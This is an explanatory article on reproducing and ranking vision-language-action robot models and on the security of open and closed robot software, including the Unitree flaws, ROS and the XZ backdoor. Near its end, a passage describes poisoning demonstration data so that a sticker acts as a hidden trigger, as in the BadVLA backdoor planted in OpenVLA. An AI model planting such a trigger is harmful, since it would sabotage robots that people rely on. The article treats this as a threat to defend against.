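Rerunning a model is simplest in a simulator, where no one has to reset objects by hand between trials. LIBERO, a popular simulated test for robot arms, has 40 tasks with 50 starting positions each, so a full test takes 2,000 trials. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran public versions of six VLAs through their own test software. On LIBERO, every score came within about two percentage points of the published one. π0.5 succeeded in 97.7% of trials, 0.8 points above its published figure. On another simulated test, SimplerEnv, two models scored 6 and 8 points below their published figures.

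Choi's team could not have come this close to the published results using the papers alone. It found these faults by comparing numbers inside its own program with those in the original code. One VLA's success rate fell from 97.8% to 42% when the software read the robot's position from the wrong place. OpenVLA crops each picture slightly before using it, a step its paper doesn't mention, and leaving it out lowers the score by about three points. GR00T needed the position of the robot's hand, which only an internal version of the simulator supplied, and without it the model scored zero.

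Even published settings can mislead researchers trying to reproduce a result. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat work on LeWorldModel, a model that learns to predict the results of actions. None of the released configuration files contained the settings that decided the outcome. The team compared its settings with those files twice, and both times wrongly concluded that they matched. The most informative check was running the released weights through the team's own test program, because this showed whether the program could produce the published score.

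Open test software is useful too, whether or not the models are open. A fair comparison gives two policies the same starting positions, so that neither has an easier test. Users of LeRobot noticed that its software could break this pairing when it ran several simulated trials side by side. If some trials finish early, their counters move ahead, and later trials start from the wrong positions. Outsiders could find this fault only because they could read the code. In *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Islam (2026) found that four trials that should have used positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 used 20, 5, 22 and 7. Islam tested simple stand-in controllers, not real VLAs, and doesn't claim that published rankings are wrong.

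### Rebuilding a set-up elsewhere

Real robots are harder to test consistently. Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so a small difference at the start can end in a missed grasp. A policy that uses flow matching generates its actions from random noise, so it may move differently when given the same image twice. The physical setup also changes between trials, because gears wear, sunlight moves across the table, and people don't put a cup back in exactly the same place each time.

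*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much some of these factors matter. It tested π0.5 and ACT, a smaller policy that learns only from demonstrations of the tasks being tested. Each result below is based on 15 trials.

| Policy and task | Standard set-up | Lights off in the box | Wrist camera moved 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, folding a towel | 60% | 7% | 40% |
| π0.5, folding a towel | 100% | 73% | 40% |
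| π0.5, putting blocks in a box | 47% | 13% | 0% |
| π0.5, pressing a button a set number of times | 27% | 7% | 7% |

A laboratory that used the same robot and weights but mounted the camera two centimetres to the left might conclude that π0.5 can't put blocks in a box.

The team responded in May 2026 with a set-up that others can copy closely for less than $1,100. It consists of the cheap SO-101 arm, two cameras, a set of objects and a photographer's light box that keeps the lighting constant. A program lays the live camera picture over a reference picture, and the user moves the camera and objects until the two match. A printed marker beside the arm helps fix the camera's position more exactly.

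The arms also differ, because people assemble them by hand. Each motor divides a full turn into 4,096 steps, and its zero point depends on how the builder fitted it. If the zero point is 57 steps out, the joint is off by five degrees. In a rough test, errors of about that size made the arm miss the objects. Users therefore put every new arm in the same L-shaped pose and record the motor readings. The software subtracts these readings from later ones and converts the results into angles, so a command refers to the same joint angles on every arm.

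To see whether this worked, Huang's team had a person with no experience of the benchmark follow the instructions to build a second copy at a different location. The team then ran four policies on the same ten tasks.

| Policy | First site (150 trials) | Second site (50 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 21% | 22% |
| SmolVLA | 29% | 28% |
| π0 | 32% | 32% |
| π0.5 | 53% | 54% |

The scores were also within three points of each other on harder versions of the tasks, with new colours or numbers of objects, which is a close match for such cheap equipment. But the same team ran both sites with identical parts, and another laboratory may have to use a different camera or light box. Huang's team says more laboratories need to try the setup.

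### How many trials are enough?

The match is less certain than it looks. If a policy succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent trials, an approximate 95% interval for its long-run success rate is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For π0.5 at the second site, this gives 0.54 ± 0.14, a range of 40% to 68%. With so few trials, even two identical sites would usually differ by several points, so it was partly luck that all four scores matched within a point. The four policies together give stronger evidence. Their average scores were almost the same at the two sites, and with 200 trials at one and 600 at the other, a shift of more than about eight points affecting all four equally is unlikely.

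Scores for single tasks are much less reliable. π0.5 stacked blocks in 33% of trials at the first site and 60% at the second, but the second score came from only five trials. Robot papers often use 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) shows that five successes in ten trials give a confidence interval of 24% to 76%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks.

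Comparing two policies takes even more work. Suppose a laboratory wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials for each policy is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For success rates of 80% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80 trials per policy. At three minutes per trial, testing both policies takes eight hours. Telling 70% from 60% takes about 356 trials per policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. On VLA-REPLICA's standard tasks, π0.5 scored 53% and GR00T N1.7 scored 42%, with 150 trials each. The formula gives about 320 for that difference, so 150 trials each isn't enough to be confident that π0.5 is better.

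Giving partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed. A pass-or-fail test discards useful information because it scores a robot that folds a towel almost completely the same as one that never moves. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a difference that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with graded scores.

Snyder's team combines graded scores with a rule for stopping early. An evidence score starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies it by 1 + *ξ*(new score − old score), where *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1 chosen using earlier results. If *ξ* is 0.5 and the new policy completes 90% of the task while the old one completes 50%, the evidence score is multiplied by 1.2. After 17 such results, it passes 20, and the evaluator can stop and call the new policy better. If the new policy is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20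 is at most 5%. In the team's tests, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods.

A success rate also doesn't show how well a robot did the task. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, had experts grade 908 successful attempts. In many of them, the robot hit things, dropped objects repeatedly or seemed to succeed by luck. Two laboratories could therefore get the same success rate without either noticing that the robot was unfit for use in a kitchen.

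### Blind comparisons

A light box makes a test repeatable but narrow. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) instead let evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks. The evaluators worked at seven universities and used Franka arms set up as they were for the DROID dataset. A central server gave each evaluator two unnamed policies. The evaluator ran one, put the objects back, ran the other, scored both from 0 to 100 and picked a winner. Lighting could vary between universities without making a comparison unfair, because both policies ran in the same light.

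Hiding the names was worthwhile because Physical Intelligence's Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn took part in the project, and two of the seven policies were versions of the company's π0.

The evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons. They also ran the other five policies on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials and produced a fuller ranking as a reference. The pairwise ranking matched the reference more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the pairwise and reference rankings used the same tasks and evaluators and shared some trials.

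RoboArena has had practical problems as well. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises it for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy. Volunteers often left assigned comparisons unfinished, according to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, and the leaderboard now marks models with few results. However, the records are public, so anyone can recalculate the ranking. They covered 3,883 sessions by July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). Nvidia reports that models rank in a similar order in its RoboLab simulator, which would make simulation an easy first check.

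A much larger project, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in the autumn, with 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. It hired up to 30 full-time operators instead of relying on volunteers. It used four robots: the SO-101, the Franka, a pair of YAM arms and Unitree's G1 humanoid. Of the eight models compared, five were VLAs with published weights and three were closed general-purpose models.

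### Turning results into a ranking

Suppose policy A beats policy B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B beats policy C in 24 of 40. A method called the Bradley–Terry model can estimate how A would do against C, even if they never meet. It gives each policy an ability score *θ* and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*A − *θ*B)).

A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so the difference between their abilities is ln 3, or 1.10. B's odds against C are 1.5 to 1, which gives a difference of 0.41. The two differences add up to about 1.50, so A should beat C about 82% of the time.

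This simple version ignores differences between tasks. If both policies fail because a task is too hard, the result is weak evidence of which one is better. Atreya's team therefore added terms for task difficulty and for policies being better at some kinds of task than others.

RoboColosseum bases its main ranking on the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. Each policy has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *β*, and

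chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)).

On a task of difficulty 0, a policy with ability 0 succeeds 50% of the time and one with ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time. On a task of difficulty 2, their chances fall to 12% and 27%. The model raises its estimate of a task's difficulty when both policies fail and lowers the estimate when both succeed.

Two attempts are too few to measure a task's difficulty well, so evaluators also rate each task from 1 to 10, and the model uses that rating as a starting estimate. The leaderboard then converts ability, *θ*, into a score similar to a chess rating, 1500 + 174*θ*.

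### Rankings that change with the robot

The RoboColosseum team also tested how well the VLAs learn new tasks. It fine-tuned each model on the same 100 demonstrations per task, with five tasks for each robot, and ran 25 trials of every task. The table gives the average share of each task the robot completed, with the policy's rank in brackets.

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
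|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.4% (2) | 91.2% (1) | 97.2% (1) | 16.3% (4) | 8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 89.0% (1) | 56.4% (4) | 52.6% (4) | 22.7% (2) | 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 71.8% (3) | 78.2% (2) | 72.1% (3) | 19.8% (3) | 11 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 55.2% (5) | 59.4% (3) | 48.3% (5) | 23.2% (1) | 14 |
| G0.5 | 58.8% (4) | 44.8% (5) | 89.1% (2) | 13.3% (5) | 16 |

Kendall's *W* measures how well such rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If all four robots had produced the same order, the rank sums would be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and their squared distances from the average of 12 would add up to 160. The actual sums give 38, so *W* is 38/160, or 0.24. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so knowing the best policy for one of these robots was almost no help in choosing one for another. No policy completed a trial on the G1. Each robot had its own tasks, so differences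 between the robots' bodies may not be the main cause of the disagreement.

The ranking of policies also changed with fine-tuning. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the blind comparisons, where it had no demonstrations of the task, but first after fine-tuning. G0.5 fell from second place to last. Across the three robots used in both tests, 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept the same order, slightly fewer than the 15 expected by chance. The two tests used different tasks and started from different versions of the weights, so fine-tuning alone may not explain the change.

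In VLA-REPLICA, Huang's team fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for the SO-101 and found that π0.5 did better, whereas Nguyen's team found that GR00T did better on the same type of arm. Neither lead is large enough to be sure of, and the tasks and demonstrations differed. Both teams could make the comparison because the models' weights are published, but settling the disagreement will take many more trials.

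The blind rankings were more consistent across sites for some robots than for others. When Nguyen's team split the sites into two random groups, the groups' rankings matched on the order of about 85% of pairs for the Franka and YAM arms, but only 59% for the SO-101. Anyone can build the SO-101 from its open design, but that evidently doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

Success was rare in the blind comparisons. The models completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, and 0.4% at tasks rated 9 or 10. No model had a success rate above 13% in any of six categories, such as stacking things or handling cloth. Yet after fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of its trials with the YAM arms. A success rate therefore means little unless the developer also explains how much the model was trained on the task.

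### Closed general-purpose models against open VLAs

The three closed models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. Nobody fine-tuned them for these robots or showed them demonstrations. At each step, the model received camera pictures, the arm's joint positions and the instruction, and replied with the next joint positions. A program checked that the movement was within safe limits, moved the arm and sent new pictures. Each trial allowed up to 30 steps.

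GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on the Franka, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the SO-101 and the YAM arms. In 901 direct comparisons between closed models and open VLAs, the closed model got further with the task in 394, the VLA did in 265, and they tied in 242.

| Closed model | Average lead over open VLAs, in percentage points of the task completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.1 |
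| GPT-6 Astra | 11.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | −7.5 |

Companies didn't sell these general-purpose models as robot controllers, so the result is impressive, and it is awkward for developers of specialised VLAs. It is much weaker evidence on whether closed robot models are better than open ones. Gemini Robotics 2 and π0.7 were not among the eight tested, and the general-purpose models were left out of the fine-tuning test, where the open VLAs did best. A fine-tuned π0.5 may still be the better choice for a factory that repeats one task all day, especially as the closed models had to wait for a remote server to respond before every movement.

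Those pauses may also have weakened the blinding, because an evaluator who saw an arm stop and wait could probably guess that a general-purpose model was controlling it. Project members Haoquan Fang and Jiafei Duan have an interest in the results because they also developed MolmoAct2, which did best of the five VLAs in every category of the blind comparisons. For the SO-101 and YAM arms, the VLAs had trained on datasets from the MolmoAct2 project, which may have given that model an advantage that hiding the models' names would not remove.

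### What outsiders can check without the weights

RoboColosseum shows that Palma's claim is too strong. Outsiders tested three closed models on the same tasks as open ones, without any company having to publish anything. RoboArena similarly lets developers run their policies on their own servers, while the evaluator's computer only sends camera images and receives movement commands. Atreya's team points out that companies can therefore enter proprietary models without sharing the weights. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes another service that tests models on real robots. Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence could use such services to get independent scores for their newest VLAs while keeping them closed.

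Remote testing requires some trust because the evaluator can't tell whether the model on the server is the one that customers get. The developer also receives the pictures from every trial and could train on them, which would soon make a fixed set of tasks a poor test. Using new tasks for each comparison, as RoboColosseum does, reduces this problem.

Other checks depend on what the developer has published.

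| Check | Hosted model | Published weights | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare it blind with other models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it on a new task | If the developer offers this | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a test years later | If the developer keeps that version | Yes | Yes |
| Switch off parts of the network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain it, or leave out some of the data | No | No | Yes |
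| Search the training data for test tasks | No | No | Yes |

Retraining matters because the same recipe can produce a better or worse policy depending on the random numbers it starts from, so a developer may have published a lucky run. Researchers rarely check for this, even when they have everything they need. *RoboSeed* (2026) audited a group of robot models and found none with complete tests of three separate training runs. Cost is an obvious reason, since repeating the first stage of MolmoAct2's robot training three times would cost roughly $50,000, at about $17,000 a run.

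Removing parts of a system shows which ones matter. An outsider can test a hosted model with its camera covered, but can't disable a layer of its network. To find out whether a group of recordings helps, someone has to train the model without them, as Shukor's team did with hobbyists' data for SmolVLA. Nobody outside Physical Intelligence can run this test on the company's private recordings.

Those private recordings also make it hard to tell whether a model has learned a general skill or may be repeating test tasks it was trained on. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that high scores on LIBERO can come from memorisation, and tests models with changed objects, positions and instructions. Outsiders can run similar tests on a hosted model, but a sharp fall in its score could mean either that it had memorised the original tasks or that the changed tasks are harder. Searching the training data is the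 direct way to find out whether it included the test tasks.

A company can change or withdraw a hosted model. RoboColosseum identifies its three closed models by service name and access date, from September to November 2026. If a company later puts a different model behind the same name, nobody outside the company can repeat those trials. By contrast, a laboratory can still repeat the fine-tuning test of π0.5 in 2030 if it has a saved copy of the weights, the public demonstrations and a working arm.

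## Is closed robot software harder to attack?

Anyone who can read a robot's software to check a result can also search it for security flaws. Keeping the code secret makes an attack harder, because the intruder has to reverse-engineer the compiled program and probe the robot from outside, and many will give up. Supporters of published code, such as Palma, reply that secrecy also hinders the people who would find and report flaws.

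Both claims are true, so the question is which side gains more from publication. Suppose attackers find a particular flaw at an average rate of *a* per year, and people who would report it find it at a rate of *d*. The chance that someone reports it before an attacker finds it is

*d* / (*d* + *a*).

If both rates are 0.2 for a closed robot, the chance is 50%. Publishing the code might double the attackers' rate to 0.4. If it also attracts enough reviewers to raise the defenders' rate, *d*, to 1.2, the chance rises to 75%, but if it attracts no reviewers, the chance falls to 33%. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in 2002 that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Whether a real robot is harder to attack when its software is closed therefore depends on who looks for flaws and whether repairs reach the machines.

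### The Go1's remote-access channel

Unitree's robots are the best-documented example of attackable closed software. In March 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, revealed that the company's Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that buyers didn't know about. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that they found it while tinkering with their own robots. Strangers could see where Go1s were and watch through the cameras of any that were online, without logging in. They could also take control of a robot if its owner hadn't changed the factory password. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point.

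The official record, GCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025), describes an "undocumented backdoor" that gave full control to Unitree and anyone else with the right digital key. It rates the severity as medium, 6.6 out of 10, partly on the assumption that an attacker needs special access. That score seems too low for the camera feeds, which needed no login.

Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained a management key for another company's remote-access service. Unitree shut the service down and said that its newer robots had a more secure version. Makris couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to spy on customers or had just programmed the robot carelessly. The affected firmware is dated May 2022, nearly three years before the official record. If Unitree had published the code, a customer could have seen much sooner that the robot was starting this service.

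### A wireless flaw in four models

Makris and Finisterre then found a more dangerous flaw in the newer robots. The Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids all used the same Bluetooth system to connect to an owner's Wi-Fi. Unitree encrypted the connection but used the same key in every robot, and the robots didn't properly check the information they received. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control, steal data and block later updates. A hijacked robot could also attack other robots nearby by itself.

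The two researchers told Unitree about the flaw in May 2025. The company stopped answering in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), and the researchers published it on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. It is unclear whether all four models received them. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but they didn't reply.

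Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on a separate Wi-Fi network. He said an owner would have to hack a robot to secure it properly. With open firmware, a skilled owner could have changed the key and shared the fix with everyone else.

A key that every robot shares has the same weakness as a secret design, because one person's discovery can expose every robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a similar problem with Unitree's firmware updates. Outsiders could obtain the material that protects an update, alter the update and have a robot trust it. The problem seemed to affect all Unitree products in February 2026, although nobody had publicly shown how to deliver an altered update to a robot. The agency's record of the wireless flaw, *CVE-2025-35027*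 (2025), says that all Unitree firmware derives from MIT's Cheetah code, so this closed software is apparently based on open code.

### What the G1 sends to outside servers

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded the G1 humanoid's internet traffic for ten minutes and found that it sent a report to servers in China every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and included data on the battery, the robot's tilt, joint temperatures and running programs.

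At that rate, the reports add up to only about 1.3 megabytes a day, far too little for video. But the paper also says that about one megabit per second went to the main server, which is roughly 8,000 times as much as the reports account for and enough for compressed video. The team found programs on the robot that handle sound, pictures and maps, but couldn't confirm that any of this data left it. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer report, says in its abstract that audio and visual data did. The shorter paper's caution is easier to defend, and a longer recording of the network traffic could settle the matter if it accounted for all the data sent.

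Whoever runs those servers can at least monitor the robot's condition, and might learn a good deal about the building if the robot also sends pictures. The team told Unitree its findings before publication, but the paper records no reply or fix.

Even so, the paper calls the G1's security design the most mature that its authors had seen in commercial robotics. The robot encrypts its configuration files and has several layers of defence, which the paper says most commercial robots lack. However, its comparison table also lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software, although one of the paper's main findings is that every unit contains the same keys. Alias Robotics sells robot security, and the paper recommends AI-based defences of the kind the company develops. The company benefits if even the best-protected robot is easy to break into, so an independent assessment would be useful.

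### The G1 flaws of August 2026

Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, spent about three months on the G1 and published two more flaws on 27 August 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes them as separate ways to take full control of the computer that moves the robot. An attacker could use one from a nearby network and the other from Bluetooth range. The second depended partly on Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's key to any Unitree account holder without checking who owned the robot. Keys evidently differed between robots by then, which suggests that Unitree had improved on the shared key of 2025.

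*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports Laflamme's warning that an intruder could spy on people or turn off collision detection in a machine weighing about 40 kilograms. A hijacked G1 could attack another, but Laflamme tested this on only two robots in the same room.

Unitree responded much better this time. It began checking ownership within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid him at least $5,000. It made the change on its own servers, so every robot was protected at once. The faults in the robot itself took longer to repair. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), firmware released on 1 September blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it.

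Secrecy made the attack more expensive. If three months of skilled work costs $30,000, few casual attackers will attempt it. But a criminal group that used the result on 1,000 robots would spend only $30 on each. Once someone publishes the method, later attackers spend very little. Giving each robot its own key is a better defence if the attacker has to repeat the work for every robot.

Researchers have continued to find flaws in Unitree's robots. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (October 2026) describes one in the Go2 with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. There were no known attacks using it.

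### Vacuums and a military robot dog

Other manufacturers of robots with closed software have had similar problems. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) describes a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums. Someone who extracted a digital certificate from one vacuum could control others in the same cloud region, watch their live cameras and read their maps of people's homes. A researcher had reported the flaw in March 2026, but it was still unfixed when James wrote about it on 17 July. SharkNinja, the American manufacturer, fixed it on its servers three days later, so publicity may have helped.

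The Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, is made by the American company Ghost Robotics. A flaw let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch through its cameras and steer it without a password. No fix had been reported when Modern Robotics wrote about the flaw in December.

### ROS and its users

Open robot software doesn't have a good security record either. The developers of ROS designed it for laboratories where everyone on the network was a colleague. The first version didn't check who was sending a command, so any program that could reach the network could read the cameras or move an arm. Researchers at Brown University scanned the internet in 2017 and 2018 and found more than 100 ROS systems that strangers could reach, some of which seemed to be real robots. They took control of one with its owner's permission.

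The newer ROS 2 can check identities and encrypt messages, but users have to turn these features on. Righetti and Boulanin report that most users of ROS and its industrial version admit they don't invest enough in cybersecurity. Any of them could better protect their own robots, but a student with a paper to finish has little reason to spend a week on it.

Closed robots can have the same problem because they often contain open middleware. The G1 combines Unitree's proprietary control software with DDS, the messaging system that ROS 2 normally uses, and Mayoral-Vilches and his colleagues found that messages inside the robot weren't encrypted. NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a flaw in the Go2, which failed to check who was sending DDS messages. The Go2 is closed, but an open robot that used ROS 2 without its security features could be just as exposed.

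### Tampering with open code

An attacker can also put a new flaw into open software by joining the project. XZ Utils is a compression tool distributed with Linux, the operating system that the G1 and many other robots use. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan did useful work on it for more than two years, gained permission to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a hidden backdoor.

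Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. He investigated and raised the alarm five weeks after the release, before most versions of Linux had adopted it. Freund hadn't set out to review the code, and the attacker had put part of the backdoor only in the packaged release, not in the public repository. Openness still helped him, because he could trace the cause without asking anyone for access. Righetti and Boulanin note that two open-source foundations then urged other projects to protect themselves against similar attempts.

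Attackers can put backdoors into closed software too. In 2020 they added one to updates from SolarWinds, an American software company, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. Nobody exposed the attack for about nine months.

### Poisoned data and weights

Righetti and Boulanin also warn that attackers could poison open datasets. An attacker might upload ordinary-looking demonstrations in which the arm drops whatever it is holding when a certain sticker is in view. A policy trained on them would seem normal until the sticker appeared. In a 2025 experiment called BadVLA, researchers planted this kind of trigger in OpenVLA. The altered model did ordinary tasks nearly as well as before, but almost always failed when the trigger appeared.

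Such a trigger is hard to find even in published weights. A user can confirm that a download matches the original by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if the file changes, but this doesn't help if the original was already poisoned.

Weight files can also carry ordinary malware. Some older formats can run code when a user opens them, and in 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that exploited this. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them, so it prevents this attack but doesn't protect against poisoned training.

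Closed data has an advantage against poisoning, because a company knows whom it paid to make its recordings. Fang's team filtered hobbyists' recordings for damaged files and poor demonstrations before training MolmoAct2, but a careful attacker's recordings could pass both checks. The advantage is smaller for a company that builds on someone else's weights, as Physical Intelligence did with π0.7. And if an employee poisons private data, outsiders can't search the data for the trigger.

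### How quickly people found and fixed the flaws

The table compares three of the closed cases with the XZ backdoor and Heartbleed, a flaw in the open encryption software OpenSSL that exposed private data on many websites.

| Flaw | Code | Time in released software before disclosure | Time from first report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils backdoor | Open | 5 weeks | About a day, by returning to an older version |
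| Heartbleed | Open | 2 years | 6 days |
| Unitree's shared wireless flaw | Closed | Unknown | More than 4 months |
| Missing ownership check on Unitree's servers | Closed | Unknown | About 2 months |
| Shark vacuum certificates | Closed | Unknown | About 4 months |

The open projects released fixes much faster, but they were responding to emergencies in software that much of the internet depends on. A volunteer who maintains a gripper driver may take months to answer an email. Owners also have to install an open project's fix, whereas a manufacturer can repair its own servers without owners having to install anything.

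Heartbleed also shows that people can overlook a serious flaw in published code for years. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models recently found more than a hundred faults in one part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. People had missed these faults even though anyone could read the code. In a test on known historical bugs, the models found 11 of 21 without hints.

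Such tools make it much easier to inspect open robot software, including packages that no human expert has time to read. They also help attackers, and a small project that receives a hundred valid reports still needs someone to write and test the fixes. AI can also help people reverse-engineer compiled programs, so manufacturers of closed software can't count on secrecy remaining as hard to overcome as it was for Laflamme.

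### Why these cases can't give a rate

None of this shows whether open or closed robots have more flaws on average. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers mostly study Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. Suppose researchers find 5 of an expensive robot's 100 flaws and 10 of a cheap robot's 20. The cheap robot will have twice as many known flaws, even though it has far fewer in total.

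On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws. Of its 255 records about robots, 167 described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255, about half, had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the records about AI software. Some of the others may have unconfirmed fixes. The results that Modern Robotics reports don't separate open products from closed ones, and the database excludes undisclosed flaws.

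A fairer test would give two independent teams the same amount of time with each robot. If one team finds *n*₁ flaws, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, the total is roughly

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. The teams have found 29 of these, so about 21 remain. The real total is probably higher because both teams tend to find the easiest flaws. Repeating this with several open and closed robots of similar price and complexity would compare them much better than counting headlines.

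### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has set security rules without such a comparison. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device, including robots. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not put products on the EU market with known exploitable flaws. Products must have secure default settings and collect only the data they need. Manufacturers must provide free security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. They must also give researchers a contact address for reporting flaws and have a policy for handling the reports. These two requirements might have helped Makris and Finisterre in 2025. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

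One duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated, like Laflamme's, doesn't trigger this deadline.

The law is easier on open software. A hobbyist who publishes code without making a business of it has no duties under the act. An organisation that gives lasting support to open software intended for commercial use counts as a "steward", and the foundation behind ROS could well be one. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and meet some reporting duties, but can't be fined under the act.

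A company that sells a robot running ROS has all the duties of a manufacturer, and so does a business that sells assembled SO-101 arms, even though the arm's design is open. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open component must tell its maintainers and share any fix it has written. This could help ROS considerably, because companies that profit from it would have to contribute some of the security work that volunteers and students have neglected.

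### US restrictions on foreign robots

The United States has concentrated on where robots come from. In June 2026, the Pentagon listed Unitree as a Chinese military company, which stops the Pentagon from buying directly from it. On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) went much further by adding foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models generally can't get the approval they need for import or sale. Companies can still sell models that the FCC approved earlier, people can keep robots they have bought, and the measure doesn't affect federal agencies.

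The rule depends on where a company makes the robot, not on the company's nationality, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An American company that builds a humanoid abroad therefore needs an exemption. Only the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name, can decide that a robot is safe enough for one, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The rule leaves out fixed industrial and medical arms. In October the FCC also gave Intel a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, as TechRadar reported in *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

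Unitree says its main existing products remain approved but future models may not be, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Publishing a robot's code doesn't exempt it from the FCC restrictions. RoboParty would presumably need an exemption to sell finished RP1 robots from China in the US, though Americans could still download the design files.

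The rule could eventually make some robots less secure. A waiver lets manufacturers update the software on robots that the FCC has already approved, but it ends on 1 January 2029, according to the testing company Nemko. Unless the FCC extends it, a laboratory that bought a G1 in 2026 might then stop getting fixes for newly discovered flaws.

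## Does open robotics help people who want to do harm?

Unlike an intruder, a malicious owner doesn't have to break into the robot, and can use open designs, code and models just as a university can. How much these add to the risk depends on what the owner could do without them, and the owner could often do the same harm with a product bought from a shop.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging the danger of publishing an AI model's weights by its marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. For example, an open language model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds very little. Looking at seven kinds of misuse, they found that earlier studies mostly had not established whether open models added risk. But open image models had clearly made it easier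 to produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent, because users could get round the safeguards and fine-tune a model on one person.

Their method has six steps. The questions on the right apply them to a free autopilot for drones.

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would misuse it, against what, and with how much money and skill? |
| Existing risk | What could that person already do with a shop-bought drone? |
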